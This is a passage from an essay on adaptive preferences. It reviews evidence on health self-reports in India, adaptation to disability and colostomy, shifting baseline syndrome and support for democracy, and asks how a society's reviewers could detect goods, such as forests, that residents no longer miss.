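| Desire theory, counting informed wants | Loss, if they would want forests once they knew them | Loss, if they would want forests once they knew them |
| Hedonism | Loss | No loss |
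| Objective list with wild nature on it | Loss | Loss |

Only the first of these theories implies that a good nobody misses is never a loss. Under the others, the residents' indifference doesn't settle the question. Depending on the theory, the reviewer has to find out what people would want if they knew forests, how much they would enjoy them, or whether forests are good in themselves.

### Discovering goods that nobody lacks

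Reviewers who discount people's indifference may make the opposite mistake and conclude that a good is missing when people rightly don't want it. Suppose a reformer reads old epics and decides that the society has lost the good of glory in battle. When the residents show no interest, he says they have adapted to a lifetime of safety. He could make the same argument about forests. But people who have lost interest in glory may know better than the poets did. Breakey points out that giving up an impossible wish, such as flying, can bring people closer to a sensible view of what is good for them.

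The danger grows with the number of candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers consider 100 things that other societies have prized and the residents don't want. Of these, 10 are really good for people and 90 are not. The reviewers' test for suspicious indifference picks out 80% of the real goods and 20% of the others. They will add 8 real goods and 18 false ones to the list, so more than two thirds of their additions will be mistakes. If the test picked out only 5% of the others, they would still add 4 or 5 false goods with the 8 real ones.

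A false good does more harm when a strong optimizer pursues it. If glory in battle goes on the list, the system will start arranging battles. Even a harmless false good takes land and labor from things people do want. Offering opportunities instead of imposing outcomes, as Nussbaum recommends, limits the damage, because a forest that nobody visits wastes land, but nobody is forced to enjoy it. If the reviewers were wrong to protect the forest, the society could still build on the land later, but it couldn't easily bring back a forest it had cleared. That is a reason to require less evidence for protecting the last forest than for adding glory in battle.

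### Earlier wants and later wants

Suppose a resident voted at thirty to keep a forest, but lost, and the forest was cleared. At sixty, she often goes to the theatre built on the site and is glad it is there. Clearing the forest was bad for her if we go by what she wanted at thirty, but good if we go by what she wants at sixty.

The argument for going by her earlier wants is that the clearing helped produce the later ones. If the later wants decide the matter, anyone with enough power to reshape people's wants can count on their approval afterwards. But she may have wanted the forest at thirty only because she grew up beside it, so if being a product of circumstances disqualifies the later wants, it seems to disqualify the earlier ones too. We also don't usually hold people to what they used to want. If Zinke's teenager becomes a happy painter, few people would say her life has gone badly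 because she once longed to be a pop star.

The case for going by her later wants is that she is the one who has to live in the city at sixty, and she has known life with and without the forest. But her later wants depend on which choice the society makes. If the forest had survived, she might have been walking in it at sixty, glad that nobody built a theatre there. If she would endorse either result once she had lived with it, the society can't use her endorsement to choose between them. It could compare how strongly she would endorse each, but by that measure the preference adjustment machine would be better than both.

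We seem to trust later wants in some cases and earlier ones in others. Most people side with the happy painter against her younger self, but they side with someone who doesn't want to become an addict against the addict he later becomes. The order of the wants can't explain the difference, since both people changed their minds. Probably we think that painting is a good way to live and addiction isn't. That judgment goes beyond what either person wants, and in the case of the clearing we would have to make a similar judgment about forests. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives had the same problem, since several differed mainly in whose wants counted, and at which time.

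Residents born after the forests were cleared never wanted them, so they have no earlier wants of their own to consult. Their grandparents wanted forests, but it isn't clear why people who died decades ago should decide what is good for people alive now. On the other hand, if the grandparents had saved a forest, their grandchildren could have walked in it and decided for themselves whether they wanted it.

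## Evidence from people who have lost or been denied a good

Almost everyone agrees that health is good, and illness or disability takes it away. Researchers can ask people who lack it how satisfied they are, how much they want it back, and whether they know they are ill. A person's answer to one question often poorly predicts her answers to the others.

### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health at Singur, near Calcutta. Widows complained about their health much less than widowers did. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen takes the difference as a sign that deprived people may not notice their ill health, or may not think it worth mentioning.

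The complaints alone can't establish this, because the widows might really have been healthier, or they might have known they were ill and not told the interviewer. Distinguishing these possibilities would require doctors' findings on the same widows and widowers.

Sen has firmer evidence in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). He describes a common observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by talking about her family. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replies that treating a lack of protest as a lack of inequality can be a serious error.

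He supports this with population figures instead of people's complaints. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, but India had only 93. Within India, the ratio ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. If India had matched the average African ratio of 102, it would have had about 30 million more women.

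This outside comparison uses evidence from people who don't share the same lack, and it works even if no woman ever complained. A reviewer in the forest society would struggle to find similar evidence. People without forests don't obviously die young, so she couldn't discover the loss by counting missing people.

### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

In 2002, Sen made a related argument by comparing two Indian states (quoted in Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap 2017, *Morbidity in India since 1944*). Kerala had the country's highest literacy and life expectancy, but its people also reported the most illness. Bihar had low life expectancy and very poor medical care, but its people reported some of the least illness. Sen thinks that people with little schooling and few doctors may mistake a treatable illness for a natural state. He adds that, compared disease by disease, Americans report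 even more illness than people in Kerala.

*Examining the changing health care seeking behavior* gives literacy rates of 94% for Kerala and 61.8% for Bihar, and reports that Kerala has the lowest mortality in India. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* shows that the gap in reported illness between Kerala and the rest of India has widened over time.

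| Year | Reported illness per 1,000 people, Kerala | Reported illness per 1,000 people, all India | Kerala as a multiple of all India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 112 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 266 | 95 | 2.8 |
| 2014 | 370 | 106 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 294 | 79 | 3.7 |

Srinivasan and colleagues compared national surveys going back to 1953 and found that reported illness in Bihar stayed far below the national average throughout.

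Low awareness in Bihar would explain this pattern, but Kerala may also have more illness to report, because people there live longer and old people are ill more often. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2002 analysis by Dilip in which the odds of reporting an ailment in Kerala were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. Dilip also warned that easy access to doctors could create artificial differences, since people who see a doctor get a diagnosis.

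In early surveys, interviewers counted someone as ill if she had been confined to bed for a day or couldn't carry on her normal activities, which other people could observe. Later surveys counted any departure from a state of physical or mental well-being. Under the later definition, a woman who has been breathless for twenty years could truthfully report no illness, because she may now regard breathlessness as normal.

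### Do disadvantaged people report less illness?

If Sen is right, one might expect disadvantaged Indians to report less illness than well-off ones. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. They found instead that people with no education were more likely than the most educated to report any illness, sickness in the past 15 days or past year, and poor health overall. The uneducated were about 2.5 times as likely to report sickness in the past 15 days, according to the summary by Srinivasan and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that researchers should be less dismissive of what people say about their own health.

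Srinivasan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a national survey from the first half of 2014, in which people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

These findings count against a strong version of Sen's claim, in which deprivation leads people to under-report illness so much that the poor look healthier than the rich. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the poor under-report illness but still report more of it than the rich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 unschooled villagers are ill and 24 report it, while 15 of every 100 graduates are ill and 14 report it. The villagers report more illness than the graduates, but they leave 16 of their 40 cases unreported, while the graduates leave one of 15. Researchers can detect this difference in under-reporting only if they know who is actually ill.

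*Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India*, which also uses data from the National Sample Survey, found that richer people reported more illness than poorer people, as Sen would expect. It cites Sen's argument as a likely explanation. But richer people can also afford to see doctors, so the finding is ambiguous in the same way as the comparison between Kerala and Bihar.

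Mukhopadhyay, Cullati and colleagues (2023) may have found a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In *Self-Reported Morbidity and Self-Rated Health among the Elderly in India*, they looked separately at whether old people reported any ailments and how they rated their overall health. Disadvantaged people typically reported fewer ailments but were more likely to rate their health as poor. It seems that many of them knew they weren't well but couldn't say what was wrong, or didn't think of it as an illness.

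A reviewer in the forest society could get similar answers. Residents might give their lives a middling score but name nothing when asked what was missing. She would miss the problem if she recorded only specific complaints. The scores alone would show that something was wrong but give her no reason to suspect the lack of forests.

### Reported illness against measured illness

*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares people's answers about their health with medical tests. It uses a sample of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 from a 2010 survey of four states. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease. Survey staff then took three blood pressure readings and tested how much air people could force out of their lungs in one second. Only about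 half the people originally surveyed had valid lung results.

People's answers substantially understated both diseases. Onur and Velamuri put the "attenuation bias" at over 80%, meaning that relying on these answers would shrink the estimated effect of a disease by more than 80%. This is different from the share of sick people who don't know they are sick. If high blood pressure reduced people's earnings by 10%, a researcher who relied on their answers would find a reduction of less than 2%.

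This is good evidence that people can be ill without knowing it, but weaker evidence that they have adapted to being ill. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so there may be nothing to get used to. A person who never sees a doctor also has to answer no when asked whether a doctor has told her she has a condition. The problem occurs in rich countries too. Onur and Velamuri cite English research in which 28% of people with high blood pressure did not report it, with an attenuation bias of 68%.

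In *Differential health reporting error among older adults in India*, Choi, Basu and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger sample of 64,866 people aged 45 and over, surveyed in 2017 and 2018. About half had no schooling. People with little or no schooling were more likely than better-educated people to say they didn't have high blood pressure or depression when the measurements indicated that they did. This difference was driven by people above the poverty line, which fits poorly with the idea that poverty itself makes people less aware of illness. For blood pressure, the raw gap between answers and measurements was also widest among people with graduate education, at about 20 percentage points, compared with 10 to 15 for everyone else.

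The depression figures are more revealing. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with a condition such as depression, and also gave them a standard ten-item questionnaire about their symptoms. Among people with no schooling, the share whose symptoms suggested depression was around 50 percentage points higher than the share reporting a diagnosis, compared with about 30 points among people with graduate education. Both measures relied on people's own answers. People could describe feeling bad when asked about particular feelings, even if they had no diagnosis to report. A resident who feels restless but has never connected this with the lack of forests is in much the same position.

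All of the Indian evidence concerns a narrower kind of belief than the one at stake in the forest society. A man with undiagnosed lung disease has a false belief about his lungs, but nobody suggests that he has stopped believing healthy lungs are good for people, or that he would refuse treatment if a doctor explained the problem.

### Satisfaction after a disability

Studies of disability measure more directly how people feel. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) review many of them in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. People with conditions as severe as paraplegia or kidney failure report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect they would have with the same conditions.

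Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested whether patients pretend to be happier than they are. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half the patients that the call came from the clinic that treated them. They told the rest only that university researchers were surveying people in the area, so these patients didn't know that the caller knew about their illness. Both groups reported the same high level of satisfaction.

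Another possibility is that patients use the scale differently. A woman with severe diabetes might call her life a 7 because she is comparing it with her worst week in hospital. The researchers therefore also asked patients and healthy people to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and an unpleasant boss to quadriplegia. If patients gave higher scores in general, they should have rated all of these higher than healthy people did. They didn't, but people with diabetes or emphysema did rate life with their own condition higher than healthy people rated it.

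The researchers also measured people's moods during daily life instead of asking them to sum up their lives. For a week, dialysis patients and healthy people carried electronic devices that beeped at random times and recorded their mood at each beep. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Together, these checks make it hard to dismiss the patients' contentment as a product of how the survey was done, and Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is real.

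They add, citing work by the psychologist Richard Lucas, that adaptation is neither universal nor complete. Pain seems to be one exception. In earlier research, people had consistently rated a condition as less bad if they had it than if they only imagined it. But *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, a conference paper by Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), reports that pain patients rated life with pain lower than other people did.

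Healthy people tend to underestimate how well they would cope with a disability, but people who have just acquired one may overestimate how much better they will soon feel. In two studies, Peeters, Smith and colleagues asked people with new disabilities to predict how their well-being, functioning and general health would change, then compared the predictions with what the patients later reported. In one study, they surveyed 55 people with new colostomies within a week of leaving hospital, after one month and after seven months. In both studies, patients expected to improve significantly in all three respects but reported little improvement.

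Residents who vote to clear a forest because they expect to get used to the loss could make the same mistake as these patients. If they did, some of their dissatisfaction would remain at the next review.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

In a colostomy, surgeons bring part of the large intestine out through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. An ileostomy does the same with the small intestine. Only some patients can later have the operation reversed. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues used this difference to study whether people adapt better to a loss they know is permanent.

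They contacted 107 patients at the University of Michigan shortly after surgery. Of the 71 who returned a first survey and knew whether their operation was reversible, 41 had reversible operations and 30 had permanent ones. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

| Measure and group | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
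|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The patients with the worse prognosis ended up happier. Their scores rose significantly on both measures, while the scores of patients who could hope for a reversal did not improve. Both groups had lived with much the same condition for the same length of time, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the pain of accepting a loss while they might still undo it, or that imagining a better future makes the present look worse.

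The study was small and shrank over time, leaving only 33 patients, 19 permanent and 14 reversible, with usable scores at both the beginning and the end. The researchers had to discard scores from patients whose operations had already been reversed, so the reversible group at six months consisted of people who were still waiting, some of whom may have been unhappy because of delays or complications. The permanent group also included more cancer patients, who might have been relieved to be alive. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the operation and for symptoms, and patients who dropped out had started with similar scores to those who stayed, but the permanent and reversible groups could still have differed in other ways.

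Patients' own accounts are mixed. *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients* reports interviews in which people with temporary stomas said the stoma was easier to bear because they knew they would get back to normal. One patient expected to feel worse if it were permanent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Michigan results, since people with a reversible condition have to guess how they would feel about a permanent one, and healthy people are bad at guessing how they would feel about a disability.

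If the Michigan result holds more widely, residents should adapt most readily when they think the forest is gone for good. After six months, a planner who clears the last forest would face fewer complaints than one who leaves the land empty and says trees might come back. The review might slow adaptation, because residents who believe the list can change have a reason to keep hoping. They might stop hoping if several reviews passed without change.

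The study also found that patients in both groups were more troubled by symptoms such as leaking bags as the months passed, yet those with permanent operations reported growing satisfaction with their lives. A reviewer who asked these patients only about their lives as a whole would have recorded an improvement and missed that their symptoms were bothering them more.

### What patients would give up to be cured

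These satisfaction scores don't show whether patients had stopped wanting their health back. To investigate this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had ten years left to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to live the rest without a colostomy. The median answer was 18 months, or 15% of the time they had left, even though these patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies.

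This method, called the time trade-off, measures how much someone values life with a condition. A patient who would give up at most 18 of 120 months to live without a colostomy values a month with one at 102/120, or 0.85, of a month without. If patients cared only about their mood, and their mood was already normal, they should refuse to give up more than a few weeks, and the figure should be close to 1.

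Dialysis patients seem to want a cure even more. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research from 1976 in which many were willing to give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys, which would make a month on dialysis worth less than half as much as a month with working kidneys. This comparison is weaker than the one for colostomies, because the study that found nearly normal moods in dialysis patients dates from 2005, and life on dialysis may have been much harder thirty years earlier.

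A patient can therefore enjoy her days, call her life a good one, and still want very much to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about things that measures of mood don't capture, including being able to do things they rarely do. They warn that a government guided by happiness alone might treat a rise in paraplegia as making nobody worse off. By the same reasoning, it might consider clearing the forests harmless if residents' moods recovered.

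Alternatively, patients may want a cure only because they overestimate how much happier it would make them. The question draws their attention to the colostomy, so they may exaggerate how much it affects an ordinary day. The 18 months would then reflect a mistaken forecast, and a reviewer would have less reason to act on it.

Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking people to think about good and bad events from their own past and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than expected. After this exercise, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher, apparently because they realized that they would adapt. But the exercise had no significant effect on how much life they would give up to avoid a disability, or on how large a risk of death they would accept for a cure.

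The participants in this experiment only imagined having a disability, so it doesn't show whether actual patients overrate a cure. But it suggests that "you'd get used to it" is a poor answer to someone who wants to keep something. A resident could agree that she would soon be just as cheerful without the forest and still vote to save it.

Loewenstein and Ubel describe another experiment in which people wanted more than comfort. Participants compared two patients who would both die after 30 days in intensive care, one of whom received better care. They then shortened that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good overall. Three quarters were willing to give up some healthy life for at least one improvement, such as better pain relief or more say in treatment. They often gave up more than a month, although the improvement affected only the last month. People seem to care more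 about how a life ends than adding up its pleasant and unpleasant days would explain.

### Wants that weaken without disappearing

The trade-off answers show that a want can survive adaptation, but *Misremembering colostomies?* provides some evidence that it weakens. The researchers surveyed 195 people who had received colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed, along with 567 members of the public. Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, meaning they would have given up more to avoid a colostomy than current patients would have given up to be rid of theirs.

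Both groups preferred normal health, so there was no complete reversal of the kind Elster's test is meant to detect, but the strength of the preference varied with people's present situation, as we would expect if they had adapted. Both groups have lived with and without a colostomy, so having experienced both is no reason to trust the former patients over the current ones. Each group has to rely on memory to judge the condition it is no longer in, and, as the title suggests, former patients may remember having a colostomy as worse than it was.

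The study also compared different people instead of following the same patients before and after a reversal. Patients who had particularly bad experiences with a colostomy may have been keener to have it reversed. If so, they would have valued life with a colostomy less even while they had one.

A few patients appear to no longer want normal function back at all. In the same interviews in which people with temporary openings spoke of returning to normal, one patient declined a possible reversal and described the opening as now part of them. But the surgeon couldn't guarantee that the operation would succeed, so the patient may have been choosing between bad options, as in the cases Baber describes, and might have accepted a cure that was certain to work. The trade-off question avoids this complication because it stipulates that normal function will return.

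*Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interview studies, found that many people came to regard their stoma as something they had to accept in order to survive. This helps explain why they accepted it, since for some of them the realistic alternative was death. Residents who gave up a forest for a theatre got less in return, and might find their loss harder to accept if they thought about that.

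### How quickly and how completely people adapt

Satisfaction can recover quickly. In *Happily Hopeless*, the scores of patients with permanent operations rose 1.3 points on the ladder in about six months. Nobody knows how much of the original loss this made up, because the researchers had no scores from before the patients fell ill. Peeters and colleagues followed patients with new colostomies for a similar period, and those patients reported little improvement. Even so, if people with paraplegia or kidney failure eventually report nearly normal moods, residents could plausibly do the same within ten years of losing a forest. A ten-year review that relied on satisfaction scores would then find very little sign of the loss.

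The disability studies suggest something like full adaptation when researchers ask about mood, but only partial adaptation when they ask what people would sacrifice. Colostomy patients still wanted normal health enough to give up more than a year of life for it. In the numerical model of the forest society, full adaptation could prevent complaints for good, but a small permanent attachment was enough to produce them eventually. Whether the reviewers discover the loss may therefore depend on whether they ask about mood or about what people would sacrifice.

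But the patients were unusually likely to keep wanting what they had lost, because they remembered being healthy, lived among healthy people, and had a researcher name the missing good and offer it to them hypothetically. Adults who saw the forests cleared would remember them, but their grandchildren would not, so the trade-off results are weak evidence about the grandchildren. Even the adults might never mention forests at a review unless somebody asked what they would give up for one.

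Colostomies and spinal injuries also happen suddenly, while a forest may disappear over decades, so ageing is a closer comparison. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people interpret "perfect health" differently from young people, and so report less decline than they would if their standard had stayed the same. They treat this as a fault in the measurement, separate from real adaptation, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect a slow loss. An old man might miss his former strength a great deal and still describe his health as nearly perfect, because he means nearly perfect for a man of 80.

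Questions that use a fixed measure can avoid this. A doctor can ask the old man how many flights of stairs he can climb and compare his answer with the one he gave at 60. Reviewers could similarly ask residents how long it takes them to reach land that nobody manages, and keep the answers to compare with those from the next review.

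## Evidence from people who never had the good

The colostomy patients could say how much they would give up to have their old lives back, but a resident born fifty years after the clearing has no earlier life to return to. Her reference level is the conditions she was born into, so she may never feel a loss.

Someone who knows forests only from pictures would be guessing if asked to trade years of life for one, so her answer doesn't help much. A low answer could mean that she wouldn't enjoy forests or that she can't imagine them. Researchers therefore mostly compare people like her with older people, or people elsewhere, who grew up with the good. These groups also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about patients.

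### Shifting baselines

Ecologists have done most of the research on people born after a loss. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. According to Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), Pauly pointed out that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural and judge later changes against them. The next generation starts with fewer fish and takes the lower number as natural. Suppose a stock halves during each of three successive careers. Each fisher sees the stock fall by half, although it falls by seven eighths over the three careers.

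The best-known test comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply within living memory. In 2005, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations and asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted. The old fishers named about five times as many species as the young ones and four times as many sites. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

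Some of this gap would exist even if nobody's sense of what is normal had shifted. Older fishers have had more years to see fishing places depleted, so a young fisher who names only a few may be accurately reporting his own experience. Stronger evidence of a shift is that few of the young fishers realized large species had ever been common. They were mistaken about the past, even though people who had caught those fish were still alive to correct them.

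Beginner fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil made a similar mistake. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older beach-seine fishers considered one species of shark overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. If the beginners thought the shark had always been scarce, they had no reason to ask what had happened to it.

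Asking everyone about the same period also reduces the advantage of a long memory. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* did this and found that older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones. The younger fishers presumably had to rely on what others told them about the earlier years, so the older fishers' knowledge seems to have only partly reached them.

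### Generational and personal amnesia

Papworth and colleagues distinguished two kinds of forgetting in a 2009 paper. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people know about the past. In personal amnesia, people forget changes that happened during their own lives and believe things were always as they are now. A reviewer in the forest society could get around generational amnesia by interviewing the oldest residents, but this would help much less if those residents had personal amnesia.

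Their evidence for generational amnesia came from a village in Yorkshire, where younger residents knew less than older ones about how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous 20 years. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) later used online questionnaires about ten bird species and also found generational amnesia among the British public. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a few participants also showed personal amnesia. They had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

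For two of the three most threatened species, the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants in this study were more likely both to understand the decline and to support conservation. If knowing about the decline caused the support, people who don't know what has been lost would be less likely to ask for it back. But older people may just be fonder of garden birds, which would probably make them both notice the birds more and want to protect them.

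Research in Arizona provides weak evidence that people can come to prefer the surroundings they are used to. Over the last century, people kept fire out of the ponderosa pine forests, which grew unusually dense. Ostergren and colleagues found in 2008 that rural residents living near the forests were less likely to agree to restoring them by thinning and controlled burning. They inferred that these residents were used to dense forest and had difficulty seeing a heavily thinned one as healthy. That may be right, but people who live near a forest also have more reason to worry about smoke or a controlled fire spreading.

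### How common the pattern is

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment. It classified each measure by whether older or younger people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered better conditions or perceived more change.

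| Subject of the study | Older people had higher baselines | Younger people had higher baselines | Unclear or conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mostly fish | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 55 | 9 | 13 |

Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, or 86%. Including the unclear measures lowers the share to 71%. The count doesn't reflect how large each difference was or whether it was statistically significant. Differences ranged from almost none in some studies to very large in others. In Italy, for example, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest did.

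Soga and Gaston acknowledge limits to this evidence. They think fisheries studies that found no effect of age may have gone unpublished, which could help explain why 22 out of 23 found one. Old people may also remember the past as better than it was, though almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Every study questioned people of different ages at one time, and nobody had followed the same population for decades to see whether its baseline fell. So today's young people might know less about fish because they spend less time outdoors, and their own children might know just as much as they do.

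At least one study of professionals found no clear effect. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 people in England who manage or monitor birds, or set population targets for them, about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Their answers did not differ significantly with experience. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a small effect, but the researchers calculated that an effect that small would hardly matter in practice.

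One plausible explanation is that people who monitor birds work with written counts, so a newcomer can look up numbers from before her time. If so, records can partly replace memory. But the records have to begin early enough, and most European wildlife monitoring schemes started late in the twentieth century, when human impacts had already passed half their present size. People also have to use them. Soga and Gaston give the example of the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where conservation targets rely on present-day data even though historical documents show a long decline in fish.

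*Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, a 2025 paper on New Zealand snapper, describes nursery habitats that people perceived as healthy even though young snapper were missing from them. This would make sense if the habitats were already degraded when people formed their idea of a healthy one. They would have noticed that the fish were missing, but their baseline would have kept them from recognizing the cause. *Fishers’ Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a 2026 study, points out that people who perceive their environment differently don't necessarily know different things about it, because perceptions are also judgments. A young fisher might know how large the old catches were and still consider today's acceptable.

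### Unusual weather on social media

A society's sense of what is normal can shift much faster than generations change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted each county's weekly posts about weather and compared places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s.

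People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect faded when those temperatures recurred year after year. In the colder part of the data, temperatures 3°C below the old average drew no extra comment in counties that had experienced them for more than five years in a row. Comments on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though the estimates there were less precise. The pattern suggests that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

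If those seven years all counted equally, people's idea of normal would be five years out of date on average. In a steady trend, they would notice only about five years' worth of change, however long the trend had lasted. In the model of the forest society with full adaptation, the felt loss also never exceeded five years of clearing. Because the most recent of the seven years count for more, the real limit on what people notice is somewhat lower. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to projections of severe warming and found that, on average, 26% of the years in this century would still seem cooler than normal.

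People had stopped remarking on the temperature, but there was no sign that their discomfort had faded in the same way. The researchers also scored how positive or negative the language was in posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made the language more negative, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure.

In the forest society, the felt loss determined both how bad people felt and whether they complained. But if people can feel worse without complaining, residents could stay slightly unhappier without forests long after they stopped mentioning them. A reviewer who tracked moods might then notice unhappiness that a reviewer who waited for complaints would miss.

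Tweet counts are an imperfect measure of what people notice, because someone might know that summers have become hotter but have nothing new to say about it. The study compared counties over time and did not follow particular people. Moore and colleagues add that news coverage may influence what people post, and that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. We also can't tell from the data whether people who grew up in the changed climate minded it as much as those who remembered the old one, which is the most important comparison for the residents' grandchildren.

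### Years lived under democracy

Nearly everyone in the studies so far had known at least some fish and some mild days. Political rights are closer to goods that a person may have lived without entirely. In *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) used about 380,000 individual survey responses from 104 countries, collected between 1994 and 2013, to test whether people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it.

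The researchers compared people in the same country in the same year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Comparing democracies with dictatorships would not have answered the question, because countries whose people want democracy may be more likely to get it. In a country that has been democratic for a century, a woman of 60 has had 30 more years of democracy than a woman of 30. In a country that became democratic ten years ago, after a long dictatorship, both have had ten years. If the older woman is more supportive of democracy than the younger one in the first country but not in the second, her age alone can't be the reason.

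Researchers found that support for democracy grows with experience of it. About 8.5 more years of democracy raised support by as much as the difference between people with primary and secondary education. This counts against the idea that everyone wants political freedom equally regardless of what they have experienced, and it fits the prediction that people who have never had a good will want it less.

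Even if support for democracy grows with experience, as the study found, many people may want democracy before they have lived under it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people support democracy after decades of living under it and 60% of people who are new to it do. Experience would make a large difference, but a clear majority of the newcomers would still be in favor. The study also doesn't establish whether the growing support is learning or adaptation in Elster's sense. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the support lasts when people go back to living under a dictatorship.

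Either way, the result suggests that when a society adds a missing good to its list, support for it may be weak at first. If the next review comes before people have had time to enjoy the good, they might vote to remove it.

### Frederick Douglass

Many people born without a liberty have demanded it anyway. Frederick Douglass was born into slavery around 1818, escaped at about 20 and became a leading abolitionist. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he writes that he was no more than seven or eight when he began to ask why he was a slave. He calls his belief that he would one day be free "an inborn dream of my human nature".

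But Douglass had plenty of chances to learn about freedom from others. Some of the enslaved people around him could say that their parents had been stolen from Africa, and he heard about an aunt who had escaped to the North. Later, in Baltimore, he told the white boys he played with that they would be free at 21 while he would be a slave for life. At about 12 he got hold of a schoolbook containing a dialogue in which a slave argues his master into freeing him. Douglass says he found words in it for thoughts that had often crossed his mind and died away because he couldn't express them. If he remembered this correctly, he wanted freedom in some form before he read the book, but he had seen free people every day of his life.

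In his first autobiography, published in 1845, Douglass says that slaves who were asked about their condition almost always claimed to be contented, because masters were known to send spies among them. He tells of a man who complained about his master to a stranger on the road. The stranger was his master, who sold him to a trader a few weeks later. Douglass also thought that better treatment made people want freedom more. He writes that a slave with a bad master hoped for a good one, while a slave with a good master wished to be his own. If this is true more generally, supplying people well with the listed goods could make them notice a missing one sooner.

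Douglass was an exceptional man recalling his childhood as an adult, in books written to help end slavery, so we can't infer from his memories how common such early wants were. But his case refutes the claim that people can't strongly want what they have never had. The claim that matters for the forest society is narrower. It is that people won't miss something nobody around them has, and Douglass's case doesn't refute it.

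### Friendship and autonomy

The fisheries studies are mostly about what people believe. A young fisher who doesn't know that grouper used to be common would presumably be delighted to catch one, since he can eat it or sell it. He still wants grouper, even though he doesn't believe there should be more of them. So even if shifting baselines are as common as they seem, they are weak evidence that people would stop wanting friendship or autonomy. They are better evidence that people would underestimate how much of either a society could have. Someone who grew up among people with one friend each might enjoy having a friend and think that one was the normal number.

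Such a mistake would also be harder to correct than a mistake about fish. A fishing port may have old landing records, but few societies have counted close friendships, and "close" may not mean the same thing in two surveys taken fifty years apart. A general decline in friendship could therefore go further before anyone could prove it.

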